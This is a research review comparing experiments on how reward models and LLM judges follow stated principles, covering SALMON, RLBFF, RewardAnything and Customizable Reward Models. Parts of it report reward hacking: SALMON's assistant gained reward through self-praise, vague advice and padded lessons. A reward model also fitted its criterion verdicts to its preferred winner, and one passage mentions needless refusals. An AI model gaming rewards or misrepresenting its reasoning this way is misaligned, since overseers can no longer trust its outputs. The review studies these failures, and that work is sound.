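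| Model | Right under a reasonable criterion (%) | Reversed, Chatbot Arena (%) | Reversed, Preference Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 67.9 | 24 | 8 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 85.0 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 72.6 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Instruct | 92.5 | 77 | 73 |

Without any criterion, the 70-billion-parameter base model agreed with 80.0% of the labels on Preference Bench, and asking it for bad answers left that figure at 80.1%. A strong general preference can therefore exist before any instruction training, which supports Clymer and colleagues' account. But at both sizes, the Instruct versions followed reasonable criteria much more often than the base models, and the larger one also followed the request for bad answers most of the time. Instruction training apparently teaches a model to act on a stated principle without erasing the underlying preference, and how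 well this works depends on the model's size.

Some of the base models' poor results may be due to the judging prompt, since base models aren't trained to answer questions in that format. They also agreed with Chatbot Arena users only 61% to 64% of the time even without a criterion, so the estimates of how many verdicts they reversed are rough.

In the false-reference experiments by Lee and colleagues, judges had more trouble with famous names and unchanging facts, which pretraining text probably repeats most, but GPT-5 overcame this almost completely. Strong knowledge from pretraining therefore makes falling back more likely but not inevitable. None of these experiments traces a scorer's preference to particular pretraining text, which would be the most direct evidence.

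### Detecting a quality and giving it weight

A scorer told to "prefer short answers" may choose the longer of two answers because it misjudged their lengths, or because it judged them correctly but gave the difference too little weight. Cao and colleagues designed *JudgeProfile* to separate judging from weighting, which they call perception and prioritization. Their judges mostly worked without stated principles, so the study describes how general preferences form.

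On each of the 87 attributes, a judge said only which answer had more of it, not whether that was good. The researchers repeated every attribute question with the answers in the opposite order, for 182.7 million calls in total, and kept a reading only if it pointed to the same answer both times. They then fitted a logistic regression for each judge:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w · d)

Here σ is the logistic function, b is a constant, and d contains the judge's 87 readings. Each reading is +1 if A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if it was unstable. The weights w measure how strongly each attribute predicts the judge's overall choice. The regression correctly predicted 82.2% of the judges' verdicts on held-out data.

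Judges often agree about the attributes but weight them differently, as the example of the two home workout plans showed. To check that the weights weren't just compensating for different readings, Cao and colleagues gave every judge's regression the same majority readings. The predictions remained nearly as accurate, at 82.0%, and the correlation between different judges' weights was still only 0.58. Even when two judges agreed on every attribute where both had a stable reading, with at least 20 such attributes, they chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

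The step that fails probably depends on the principle. The table shows how often two judges agreed about an attribute when they disagreed about the overall winner.

| Attribute | Agreement between judges (%) |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.2 |
| Organization | 94.4 |
| Formality | 86.8 |
| Factual accuracy | 64.3 |
| Internal consistency | 60.3 |

Judges can nearly always tell which answer is more verbose, so a judge that fails to follow "prefer short answers" is more likely to have given the principle too little weight than to have misjudged length. A judge that fails to follow "prefer the factually accurate answer" may well have been unable to detect the errors. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but shared mistakes about length seem unlikely.

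The study's evidence for shared perception depends on discarding unstable readings, which is an important weakness. With a single reading per attribute, judges agreed on 76.5% of the attribute comparisons, almost as often as on the overall winner (76.7%). When two judges chose different winners, both had stable readings for only 22% of the attribute comparisons. A swap test also suggests that judges perceive attributes differently. Replacing a judge's attribute readings reduced prediction accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, whereas replacing its weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B reduced it by 2.3. Cao and colleagues warn that the swaps differ in size, so these figures don't show which step matters more.

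Still, correcting the weights alone helped. The researchers fitted new weights to the reference labels of each of 17 datasets and left the judges' attribute readings unchanged. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, with gains for all 21 judges. Without RM-Bench, whose pairs have obvious differences in style, the average gain was about four percentage points.

For principle-following, the most informative result comes from naming criteria in the prompt. Four judges received a rubric listing the six attributes that best predicted each dataset's labels, and accuracy rose for all four, by 1.2 to 3.0 points. On a scale where 100 means a judge's weights perfectly match the target weights, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 51 to 72, but the smaller Qwen3.5-4B fell from 59 to 54. Naming a criterion therefore does not guarantee that a judge gives it the intended weight. However, the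 rubric didn't state how important each attribute was, so the judges had to supply some of the weights themselves.

The weights that count as correct also differ between datasets. Always choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labelled by an AI model, but only 27% in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. Reward models trained on datasets that differ in this way could therefore learn opposite general preferences about length.

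### Criterion verdicts that follow the final choice

A reward model that writes a verdict for each criterion before it names a winner may still rely on a general preference, even though readers can check each step. Chen and colleagues found in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a model rewarded only for the final winner can fit its criterion verdicts to its choice of winner.

Suppose a model writes five criteria for comparing responses A and B. The correct verdicts are A, A, B, tie and A, and A is the overall winner. If the model writes A for all five, it earns the same reward for its final answer as it would by getting all five right, so nothing in its training discourages the two false verdicts.

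To reward individual verdicts, Chen and colleagues use the separate small model that judges one criterion at a time. This probe, as they call it, has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 pairs annotated by a much larger Qwen model. For each criterion, it outputs A, B or a tie. The main model's extra reward is the share of its criterion verdicts that match the probe's. For the model that wrote A five times, that share is 3/5 if the probe is right. The researchers kept the probe's weights fixed so that it couldn't pick up the main model's habits.

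They also showed the model high-quality reference rubrics during training to teach it which criteria to write. The table gives results for each combination on held-out comparisons with written human feedback.

| Training | Final winner right (%) | Criteria match the human feedback (%) | Criterion verdicts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Reward for the final winner only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
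| Final winner and reference rubrics | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Final winner and probe | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| All three | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Reference rubrics mostly improved the choice of criteria, while the probe mostly improved the verdicts. When the researchers left out the probe's reward but kept measuring its agreement with the model, agreement fell sharply while the reward for the final winner kept rising. This suggests that the model was increasingly fitting its reasons to its conclusion, though something else could have made it worse at judging single criteria.

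The remedy may be flawed because the probe learned from evaluations in which the larger Qwen model gave its criterion verdicts and final winner together. The researchers kept only evaluations whose winner matched the label. If the larger model adjusted its verdicts to fit its winner, the probe may have learned some of the same bias. Judging one criterion at a time would reduce this but might not remove it. The figures also aren't a fully independent human check, because another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned the human feedback into reference evaluations and scored the results.

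The probe's size mattered less than its training. An 8-billion-parameter probe did no better on average than the 4-billion-parameter one, and an untrained 32-billion-parameter probe did worse than both. The full system improved final verdicts only modestly. Its 4-billion-parameter version averaged 79.7% across RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3% for training on the final winner alone.

In these experiments, the model wrote its own criteria. A model with the same tendency might also fit its verdicts to the answer it prefers when a user supplies the criteria, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The judge o4-mini made a similar error in Xiong and colleagues' one-pass test, where one criterion affected its verdict on another.

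### When the general preference is useful

A scorer without any general preference would also do badly, because no principle mentions everything that matters. Taken literally, "prefer short answers" ranks an empty reply first. It also gives no reason to prefer a true answer over an equally short false one. In both cases, people expect the scorer to consider usefulness and truth as well.

Pitis and colleagues' context decomposition bound shows where such judgments help and where they hurt. Write p(z) for the probability that the user has context z in mind, given the prompt, and Δ_z for the true difference in score between two answers under that context. A hat marks the model's estimates. The overall difference is an average over contexts:

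Δ = Σ p(z) Δ_z

Δ̂ = Σ p̂(z) Δ̂_z

Now suppose that the user has exactly one context in mind, c. Then p(c) is 1, every other context has probability 0, and Δ = Δ_c. Suppose also that the model settles on a single guess, ĉ, so Δ̂ = Δ̂_ĉ. The error is therefore

Δ − Δ̂ = Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ

Subtracting and adding the model's estimate under the true context, Δ̂_c, changes nothing:

Δ − Δ̂ = (Δ_c − Δ̂_c) + (Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ)

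The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The term |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the judging error, which was 0.5 in the bread example. The term |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ| is the error from guessing the wrong context, which was 1.5. A wrong guess adds no error if the model would score the two answers the same way in both contexts. For instance, a model that mistakes a nurse for a doctor may still prefer the same reply to a medical question.

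The error is split between guessing the context and judging the answers, in proportions that depend on how detailed the context is. With no context, there is nothing to guess, so all of the error comes from judging. If the context stated which answer the user prefers, judging would be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as writing the ideal answer. A written principle falls between these extremes, and the better it covers what the user cares about, the less judging depends on guesses about the user's preferences.

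A general preference is a reasonable guess about the context when the user hasn't stated one, but it becomes a source of judging error once they have. Suppose a model's estimate under a stated principle gives a weight of 1 − λ to the correct difference and λ to its general preference. In the bread example, the correct difference under "prefer short answers" was 1.5 in favour of the short answer. If the model generally prefers the long answer by 0.5 and λ is 0.25, its estimate is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.0. This is too low, but the model still picks the right winner, as it would for any λ below 0.75. If it generally prefers the long answer by 3.0, it picks the wrong winner once λ exceeds one third. Falling back slightly is therefore often harmless when the general preference is weak, but leads to wrong verdicts when it is strong.

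Pitis and colleagues tested Mistral CARM on 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes. With no context, it agreed with the users 77.2% of the time. Agreement rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, but to 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which answer the user had chosen. This suggests that wrong guesses about the context caused more of the errors than misjudging the answers, and that the model's general preference was almost as good as an explicit guess. The 90.9% is probably too high, though, because a context written after seeing the user's choice may partly reveal it.

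How much a general preference helps also depends on the person. The researchers wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would. The table shows how often CARM agreed with those labels when given no profile, a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of the user's choices, or the true profile.

| User | No profile (%) | Profile inferred from 32 choices (%) | True profile (%) |
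|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9 | 78.8 | 80.8 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 5 | 53.0 | 60.5 | 67.2 |

Without any information about the user, CARM's general preference was right on almost four in five pairs for the second user but wrong on more than two thirds for the third. GPT-4 Turbo simulated these users' preferences, so the range among real people could be narrower or wider. But for users like the third and fourth, a developer who leaves the principle vague and relies on the model's defaults gets worse results than chance.

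## Which training data and methods help a model follow new principles?

Developers can try to reduce a reward model's reliance on its general preference by changing its training data or training method. The number of principles in the data may matter, as may their variety and whether the same preference pair appears under principles that favor opposite responses. A dataset can have one of these features without the others. For example, a thousand rewordings of "be clear" make a large set with little variety. A set with only "prefer short answers" and "prefer long answers" is very small, but if every pair appears under both, a model can't beat chance without using the principle.

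The table compares the training data of four projects.

| Training data | Distinct principles | Training items | Source of the principles | Same pair under opposing principles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMON | 10, each with a negated version | 9,800 prompts with two answers each | Written by hand | Not systematically |
| RewardAnything | 150 | About 4,000 ranked lists (173,000 pairs) | Written by hand | No |
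| RLBFF | 1,414 | 33,000 single answers, each marked yes or no | Taken from people's written feedback | No |
| Customizable Reward Models | 95,511, including the test sets | About 9,000 comparisons, each used twice | Written by GPT-4o after reading the answers | Yes, always |

As the number of principles rises, the model sees each one less often. If each list in SALMON's data contains three of the ten principles, as in the paper's example, each principle appears about 2,900 times. In RewardAnything's data, each principle comes with about 27 lists. Counting its 173,000 pairs overstates the size of the set, because a list of ten answers contains 45 pairs that all share one prompt and one principle. In the RLBFF data, each principle appears about 23 times on average. The comparisons that Jia and colleagues used can contain about 97,000 criteria, and 95,511 distinct criteria appear in them, so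 nearly every one appears only once.

Repetition could matter because a model that sees a principle thousands of times can learn a fixed response to that sentence. If every principle appears only once, the model has to learn something about interpreting principles in general. But differently worded principles can mean the same thing. The most common adjectives in the GPT-4o criteria include "detailed", "comprehensive", "direct" and "clear", so many of the 95,511 criteria probably describe much the same qualities.

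### Number and variety

In RLBFF, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA drew their principles from people's comments on real answers. They started with 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two answers and up to three people's comments on each answer. They used DeepSeek-V3 to list the principles implied by each comment, mark whether the answer met each principle (yes, no or partially) and quote the words that supported each judgment. For example, if a reviewer liked a fix to some code but wanted inline comments, the result might be the principle "includes inline comments", marked "no".

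The researchers then removed most of this material. They dropped principles whose supporting quotation didn't match the comment, and the 13.8% marked "partially". They also dropped "helpfulness", because it describes the answer as a whole. They kept a remaining principle only if all the other annotators had raised a similar one, judged by how close the phrases were in an embedding model, which represents texts as points in space. This last step had by far the largest effect, cutting about 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the annotators' different versions of the same point left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles, and the majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

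The consensus step makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the kind of principle that is hardest for reward models. It keeps only qualities that all three annotators noticed, so if one found an answer too cheerful and the other two didn't mention its tone, that principle is dropped. The figure of 1,414 principles also overstates their variety, because more than half are a single word, and "clarity" and "clarity of guidance" count as two.

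Wang and colleagues tested how strict the consensus step should be by varying the similarity threshold. The table gives the results for the fast version of their reward model.

| Threshold | Training samples | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (loosest) | 95,000 | 82.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.8 | 33,000 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 (strictest) | 11,000 | 81.9 | 73.7 |

Nearly tripling the data didn't improve scores, and cutting it by two thirds lowered them by only a few points. But this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because lowering the threshold adds samples, less reliable labels and probably rarer principles at the same time. Both benchmarks also mostly reward correct answers, so they can't show whether the model got better at following unfamiliar principles.

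A second experiment comes closer. The researchers trained another model on a single principle, helpfulness, using answers that all three annotators had rated either clearly helpful or clearly not. They compared it with the model trained on many principles, which they tested in two ways.

| Principles in training | Principle at test time | RM-Bench (%) | RM-Bench, hard pairs (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
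|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| 1,414 principles | "Accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
| 1,414 principles | One chosen for each category | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training on many principles can help even a user who needs only one. The gain on hard pairs, where a wrong answer often looks more impressive, is 7.4 points. However, the models in the first two rows differ in three ways. They were trained on different principles, their labels came from different judgments, and one was given "accuracy of information" at test time, which suits benchmarks about correctness better than "helpfulness" does. On JudgeBench, the benefit of training on many principles disappears unless the tester also chooses a suitable principle for each category.

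None of the four projects varies the diversity of principles alone. The sets with more principles also have different labels, formats and sources, so comparing projects can't show what the extra principles contributed. An experiment could isolate the effect of diversity by keeping the prompts, the number of training items and the labelling method the same, drawing the principles from, say, two, five or twenty broad categories, and testing every model on a category that none of them had seen.

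### How SALMON builds its labels

Sun and colleagues had no human labels for their principles, so they used the assistant they were training to produce them. This assistant, Dromedary-2, was a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Dromedary-2 writes two answers, A and B, to each of the 9,800 prompts.
2. For each of the ten principles, the same model chooses the better answer. The score is the difference between its log probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B, averaged over both orders of presentation.
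3. For each prompt, a program draws a random subset of the principles and replaces some of them with negated versions.
4. The principle with the largest gap between the two answers decides the label.
5. The reward model reads the prompt, one answer and the list of principles, and learns with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the labelled winner higher.

In the paper's example, the list contains "concise", "ethical" and "specific", and "ethical" is the negated one.

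| Principle | Score of A | Score of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A, by 1 |
| Ethical, negated | 3 | 5 | A, by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A, by 1 |

The principle with the largest score gap decides the label. Here that is the ethics principle, on which B scores higher, but the program negated it, so A wins. Without the negation, B would have won, although A is better on the other two principles and both answers have a total score of 11. Examples like this force a model to use the list of principles in its input, because changing one word in the list reverses the label on the same two answers.

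But the procedure creates one training item per prompt, so a model isn't normally trained on a principle and its negation with the same answers. Each principle still appears in both forms across the dataset, with different answers, which should weaken the link between general quality and the label. The size of this effect depends on how often the program negates a principle, which the paper doesn't report.

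In Step 4, the reward model also learns to settle conflicts between principles by preferring the answer that does better on the principle where the two answers differ most, rather than by using a weighted sum or a priority order. A user who lists three principles has no way of knowing this.

Some of the negations are also faulty. The "concise" principle asks for an answer that deals with the task efficiently and succinctly, but its negation asks for one that avoids answering the question directly. A long answer can still be direct, so if the program reverses the score, as in the example, the reward model sometimes learns to prefer a thorough, direct answer when the instruction asks for an evasive one. Sun and colleagues report that negated principles helped the reward model understand prohibitions, but they give no results for a version trained without them.

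Before training the reward model on the 9,800 prompts, Sun and colleagues trained it on 320,000 ordinary preference pairs with no principles, half from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness and half from a Stanford collection. The model had therefore already learned a general preference before its training included principles.

### Principles introduced only during reinforcement learning

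Sun and colleagues changed the principles when they trained the assistant with the finished reward model. Of the 14 principles, six came almost unchanged from the reward model's training data and a seventh was a reworded principle from the same data. The other seven were new to the reward model, such as being careful with numbers, protecting private information and using vivid language. For each prompt, a program picked three principles at random, and it picked "consistent reasoning" more often for reasoning questions.

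In early runs, Sun and colleagues found three ways the assistant gained reward without giving better answers. It offered general advice without a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and added unnecessary lessons, such as a second worked example after solving a maths problem. They wrote a new principle against each behaviour and kept the same reward model instead of collecting new human preferences. They describe all three principles as very effective, but report a direct measurement only for self-praise.

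That test uses pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a passage added to one answer declaring it helpful, accurate and safe. The paper doesn't specify which answer received the passage, but some models score far below 50%, which suggests it was the worse one. The table shows how often each scorer picked the better answer.

| Scorer | Helpfulness test (%) | Harmlessness test (%) | Self-praise test (%) |
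|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model before training on principles | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Reward model with safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Reward model with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Reward model with principles against self-praise | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Dromedary-2 as a judge, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

The rise from 17.3% to 89.8% is strong evidence that the reward model can follow a principle it has never seen. Both rows use the same weights and pairs, so the new principles must have changed the model's choice on at least 72.5% of the pairs. None of the ten training principles mentions comments that an answer makes about itself, and the new ones reverse a strong tendency. Scores on the other two tests drop only slightly.

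It is also an easy case. The researchers added the same passage to every answer they altered, so the reward model only had to detect one distinctive piece of text, and they knew what that text was when they wrote the principle. The test is closer to removing a known fault than to following an unfamiliar user's taste.

From the scores in the table, the reward model seems to have inherited its weakness for self-praise, along with its ability to read principles, from Dromedary-2, which wrote its labels. The reward model got 56.3% on the self-praise test before it learned from principles, and 15% to 17% afterwards with ordinary principles. Dromedary-2 got only 20.0% when asked for the more helpful answer. Any project that uses a language model to label its data runs the same risk, including RewardAnything and the Customizable Reward Models.

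Changing the principles moved accuracy by 13 points on the helpfulness test and 7 points on the harmlessness test, but mostly downward. With the matching principles, the reward model beat its earlier version by less than one point on each test. These principles are also close to its training principles, since the safety example that the paper quotes, about not endorsing risky activities, is part of the one on ethics.

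In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the base LLaMA-2 model three times, each time for 20 to 50 steps with a different set of principles. The 11 principles on harmlessness and the eight on honesty were written after the reward model was finished. They then tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

| Test questions | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
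|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Harmless | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Honest | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Each set of principles gave the best or joint best result on its own topic, but the gains were only two or three points, and the honesty principles raised the helpfulness score as much as the helpfulness principles did. The clearest effect was that the harmlessness principles lowered the helpfulness score by four points.

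Sun and colleagues illustrated the differences by having Dromedary-2 write 64 answers to a request and letting the reward model choose the best under each set of principles. When the request was for a hacking forum on the dark web, the reward model chose a long refusal with a list of sites that teach legal security skills under the helpful principles. It chose a short refusal under the harmless principles, and an answer explaining that the model can't search the dark web under the honest ones. They acknowledge that they hand-picked these examples.

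Two other results are harder to credit to the principles. The researchers used a set of purely helpful principles to reduce needless refusals by LLaMA-2-Chat, but they measured the result with MT-Bench, which doesn't count refusals. The model's score rose from 6.88 to 6.95. The finished Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, up from 6.91 before reinforcement learning. But GPT-4 graded the test, and the reward included a bonus for long answers to general questions because GPT-4 and human users tend to prefer them.

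### Training on pairs with opposite winners

Jia and colleagues used every comparison under opposing criteria and trained for at most three passes through the data on a single graphics card. They also ran several variants of the 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives each variant's average accuracy over the original, reversed and three harder test sets. The last two columns show q, the share of pairs on which the scorer follows the criteria, and a, the share of its errors that fall on reversed items. Both come from applying the reversal test's mixture model to the held-out criteria.

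| Version of Qwen3-4B | New topics (%) | New criteria (%) | q | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no training | 75.7 | 69.7 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Trained to score one answer at a time | 71.1 | 70.9 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Trained to compare two answers | 93.9 | 93.8 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Trained to compare two answers, with altered criteria | 95.6 | 94.6 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The model in the second row learned from the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and it followed the criteria less often than the untrained judge did. But its errors fell equally on original and reversed items, while the judge made two thirds of its errors on reversed ones. Training on opposing pairs seems to have removed the bias towards the general preference without teaching the model to apply the criteria well. A developer who looked only at the gap between original and reversed accuracy would think this model was nearly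 as good as the best one.

Jia and colleagues attribute the failure to scoring each answer alone, because a criterion such as "detailed responses with in-depth analysis" is relative. This is plausible, but Mistral CARM, which Pitis and colleagues trained on reasonable reversals, also scores each answer alone, and it picked the right winner on 98.5% of new prompts. Mistral CARM had an easier test and had already learned to score answers from ordinary preference data, whereas Jia and colleagues' model had to learn both a scoring scale and how to use criteria from about 9,000 comparisons.

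The altered criteria in the last row were made with the same three changes as the harder test sets. Training on them raised average accuracy by only 1.7 points on new topics and 0.8 points on new criteria. Most of that gain came from the test with replaced criteria, where accuracy on new criteria rose from 87.8% to 90.5%. Because the training and test alterations were of the same types, the gain may not carry over to other kinds of messy input, such as user criteria that contradict each other outright.

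Larger models did better on new criteria, up to a point. Training raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 61.2% to 89.3%. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 94.4%, no better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

The paper doesn't test a model trained with criteria on the original labels but not the reversed copies. Such a model would show how much of the gain comes from opposing pairs and how much from practice at reading criteria. If it did well on original items and badly on reversed ones, the gain would be due to the opposing pairs. The comparison of Mistral RM and Mistral CARM is some evidence for this, since training mostly on reversals made the model change more of its verdicts when the principle favored bad answers. But that training also gave the model its first practice with stated criteria.

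Another gap is that all of Jia and colleagues' criteria describe what a user likes, though the researchers plan to add dislikes later. A model trained only on likes might handle "avoid headings" badly, and the tests on held-out criteria wouldn't reveal it. SALMON's data contain few principles, but some are explicit prohibitions.

### Reinforcement learning on rankings

Yu and colleagues trained RewardAnything with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The reward model is a language model that reads the principle, the prompt and all the answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. GRPO samples several such evaluations of the same input and gives each a reward. It then makes evaluations with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model.

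The reward combines accuracy and format:

Reward = 0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × format

Suppose three evaluations have perfect format and accuracy of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.83, 0.66 and 0.49, which average 0.66. Training makes the first more likely because its reward is 0.17 above the average, and the third less likely because its reward is 0.17 below. This process doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain, so the model keeps whatever reasoning tends to lead to good scores.

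The accuracy part compares the evaluation with the merged verdict of the four labelling judges. It gives partial credit for scores close to theirs and measures how well the rankings agree, especially about the top answers. It penalizes putting two answers in the wrong order more heavily when their quality is very different, so if the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers is a worse error than swapping the last two. It also rewards the model for giving scores with an average and spread similar to the judges'. This last reward has little to do with principles, and is one way the model could pick up the judges' habits.

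The format part checks that the reasoning is present, the output is readable and complete, and the scores agree with the ranking. Yu and colleagues then removed or replaced one component at a time and measured accuracy on RABench.

| Version | Accuracy on RABench (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything-8B | 81.9 |
| No reward for format | 78.5 |
| Credit only for exact matches with the judges | 78.2 |
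| No reasoning before the scores | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 71.3 |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 62.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the labelled output, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by nine points, leaving it below the version that never sees a principle. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on the same data raised it by more than ten points. Yu and colleagues conclude that supervised training tends to overfit and memorize, while GRPO generalizes better.

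Reasoning matters more than the format reward, since turning reasoning off lowers performance by eight points. Performance also drops when the scorer compares pairs instead of lists, which fits with the failure of Jia and colleagues' pointwise model. In both cases, the scorer did better when given more of the competing answers at once.

### Why the ablations don't show that reinforcement learning generalizes better

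The results for RewardAnything and the Customizable Reward Models seem to conflict. Supervised training produced the worst score in one project (62.3%) and the best in the other (about 95%). The model that scored about 95% had only supervised training and was also tested on new criteria, so a general rule that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised training memorizes can't explain the difference.

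The RewardAnything result doesn't establish memorization, even within its own project. A model that memorizes does well on its training principles and badly on new ones, but RewardAnything reports the supervised version's score only on new principles. If that version also scored about 62% on the 150 training principles, it learned the task badly, and its low score wasn't caused by the principles being new.

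The supervised version may have learned badly for a simpler reason. The training data, as the paper describes them, contain scores and rankings but no reasoning. Unless the researchers added some, the supervised version learned to give scores without reasoning first, and the full model loses eight points when it does that. The supervised version also had to learn to reproduce a list of numbers from only about 4,000 examples, and the loss penalized a near miss on a score like any other error. Reinforcement learning gave partial credit for near misses and let the model reason.

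The supervised model in the other project had a much simpler task, which was to read two answers and a list of criteria and output one probability. It also had opposing pairs and nearly 100,000 different criteria, and its test criteria came from the same writer as its training criteria. Any of these might explain its high score. Two kinds of supervised training in that project differ by about 24 points, which is more than the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training in RewardAnything. The model's input and required output may matter as much as the training method.

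The supervised version that Yu and colleagues compare to SALMON resembles it only loosely. SALMON's reward model outputs a single number and learns from Bradley-Terry comparisons, whereas Yu and colleagues' model learns to imitate written evaluations, so the supervised version's poor result is weak evidence about SALMON's method.

Wang and colleagues used supervised training and GRPO on the same set of principles, which makes their comparison more useful. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because they used supervised training for the fast version of their model and GRPO for the reasoning version.

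| Version | Starting model | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | PrincipleBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers immediately | Llama-3.3-70B | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| GRPO, reasons first | Qwen3-32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The version with reinforcement learning is better on the two benchmarks that mostly test correctness and worse on the one that tests principles. The models differ in size, family and whether they reason, so we can't attribute any of these gaps to the training method alone. Still, the results count against the idea that reinforcement learning is always the better way to teach a model to follow principles. Reinforcement learning is also more expensive. Wang and colleagues trained only one reasoning model because of the cost, and it takes more than ten seconds per task, while their fast model takes less than a tenth of a second.

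Researchers could separate the effects of method and data by training RewardAnything's model on Jia and colleagues' opposing pairs, and a pairwise classifier like theirs on RewardAnything's lists, then testing these two models and the two originals on both sets of new principles. If the classifier did well only when its training data contained opposing pairs, the data would explain the difference. If GRPO did well with both training datasets and supervised training with only one, Yu and colleagues' conclusion would have much better support.
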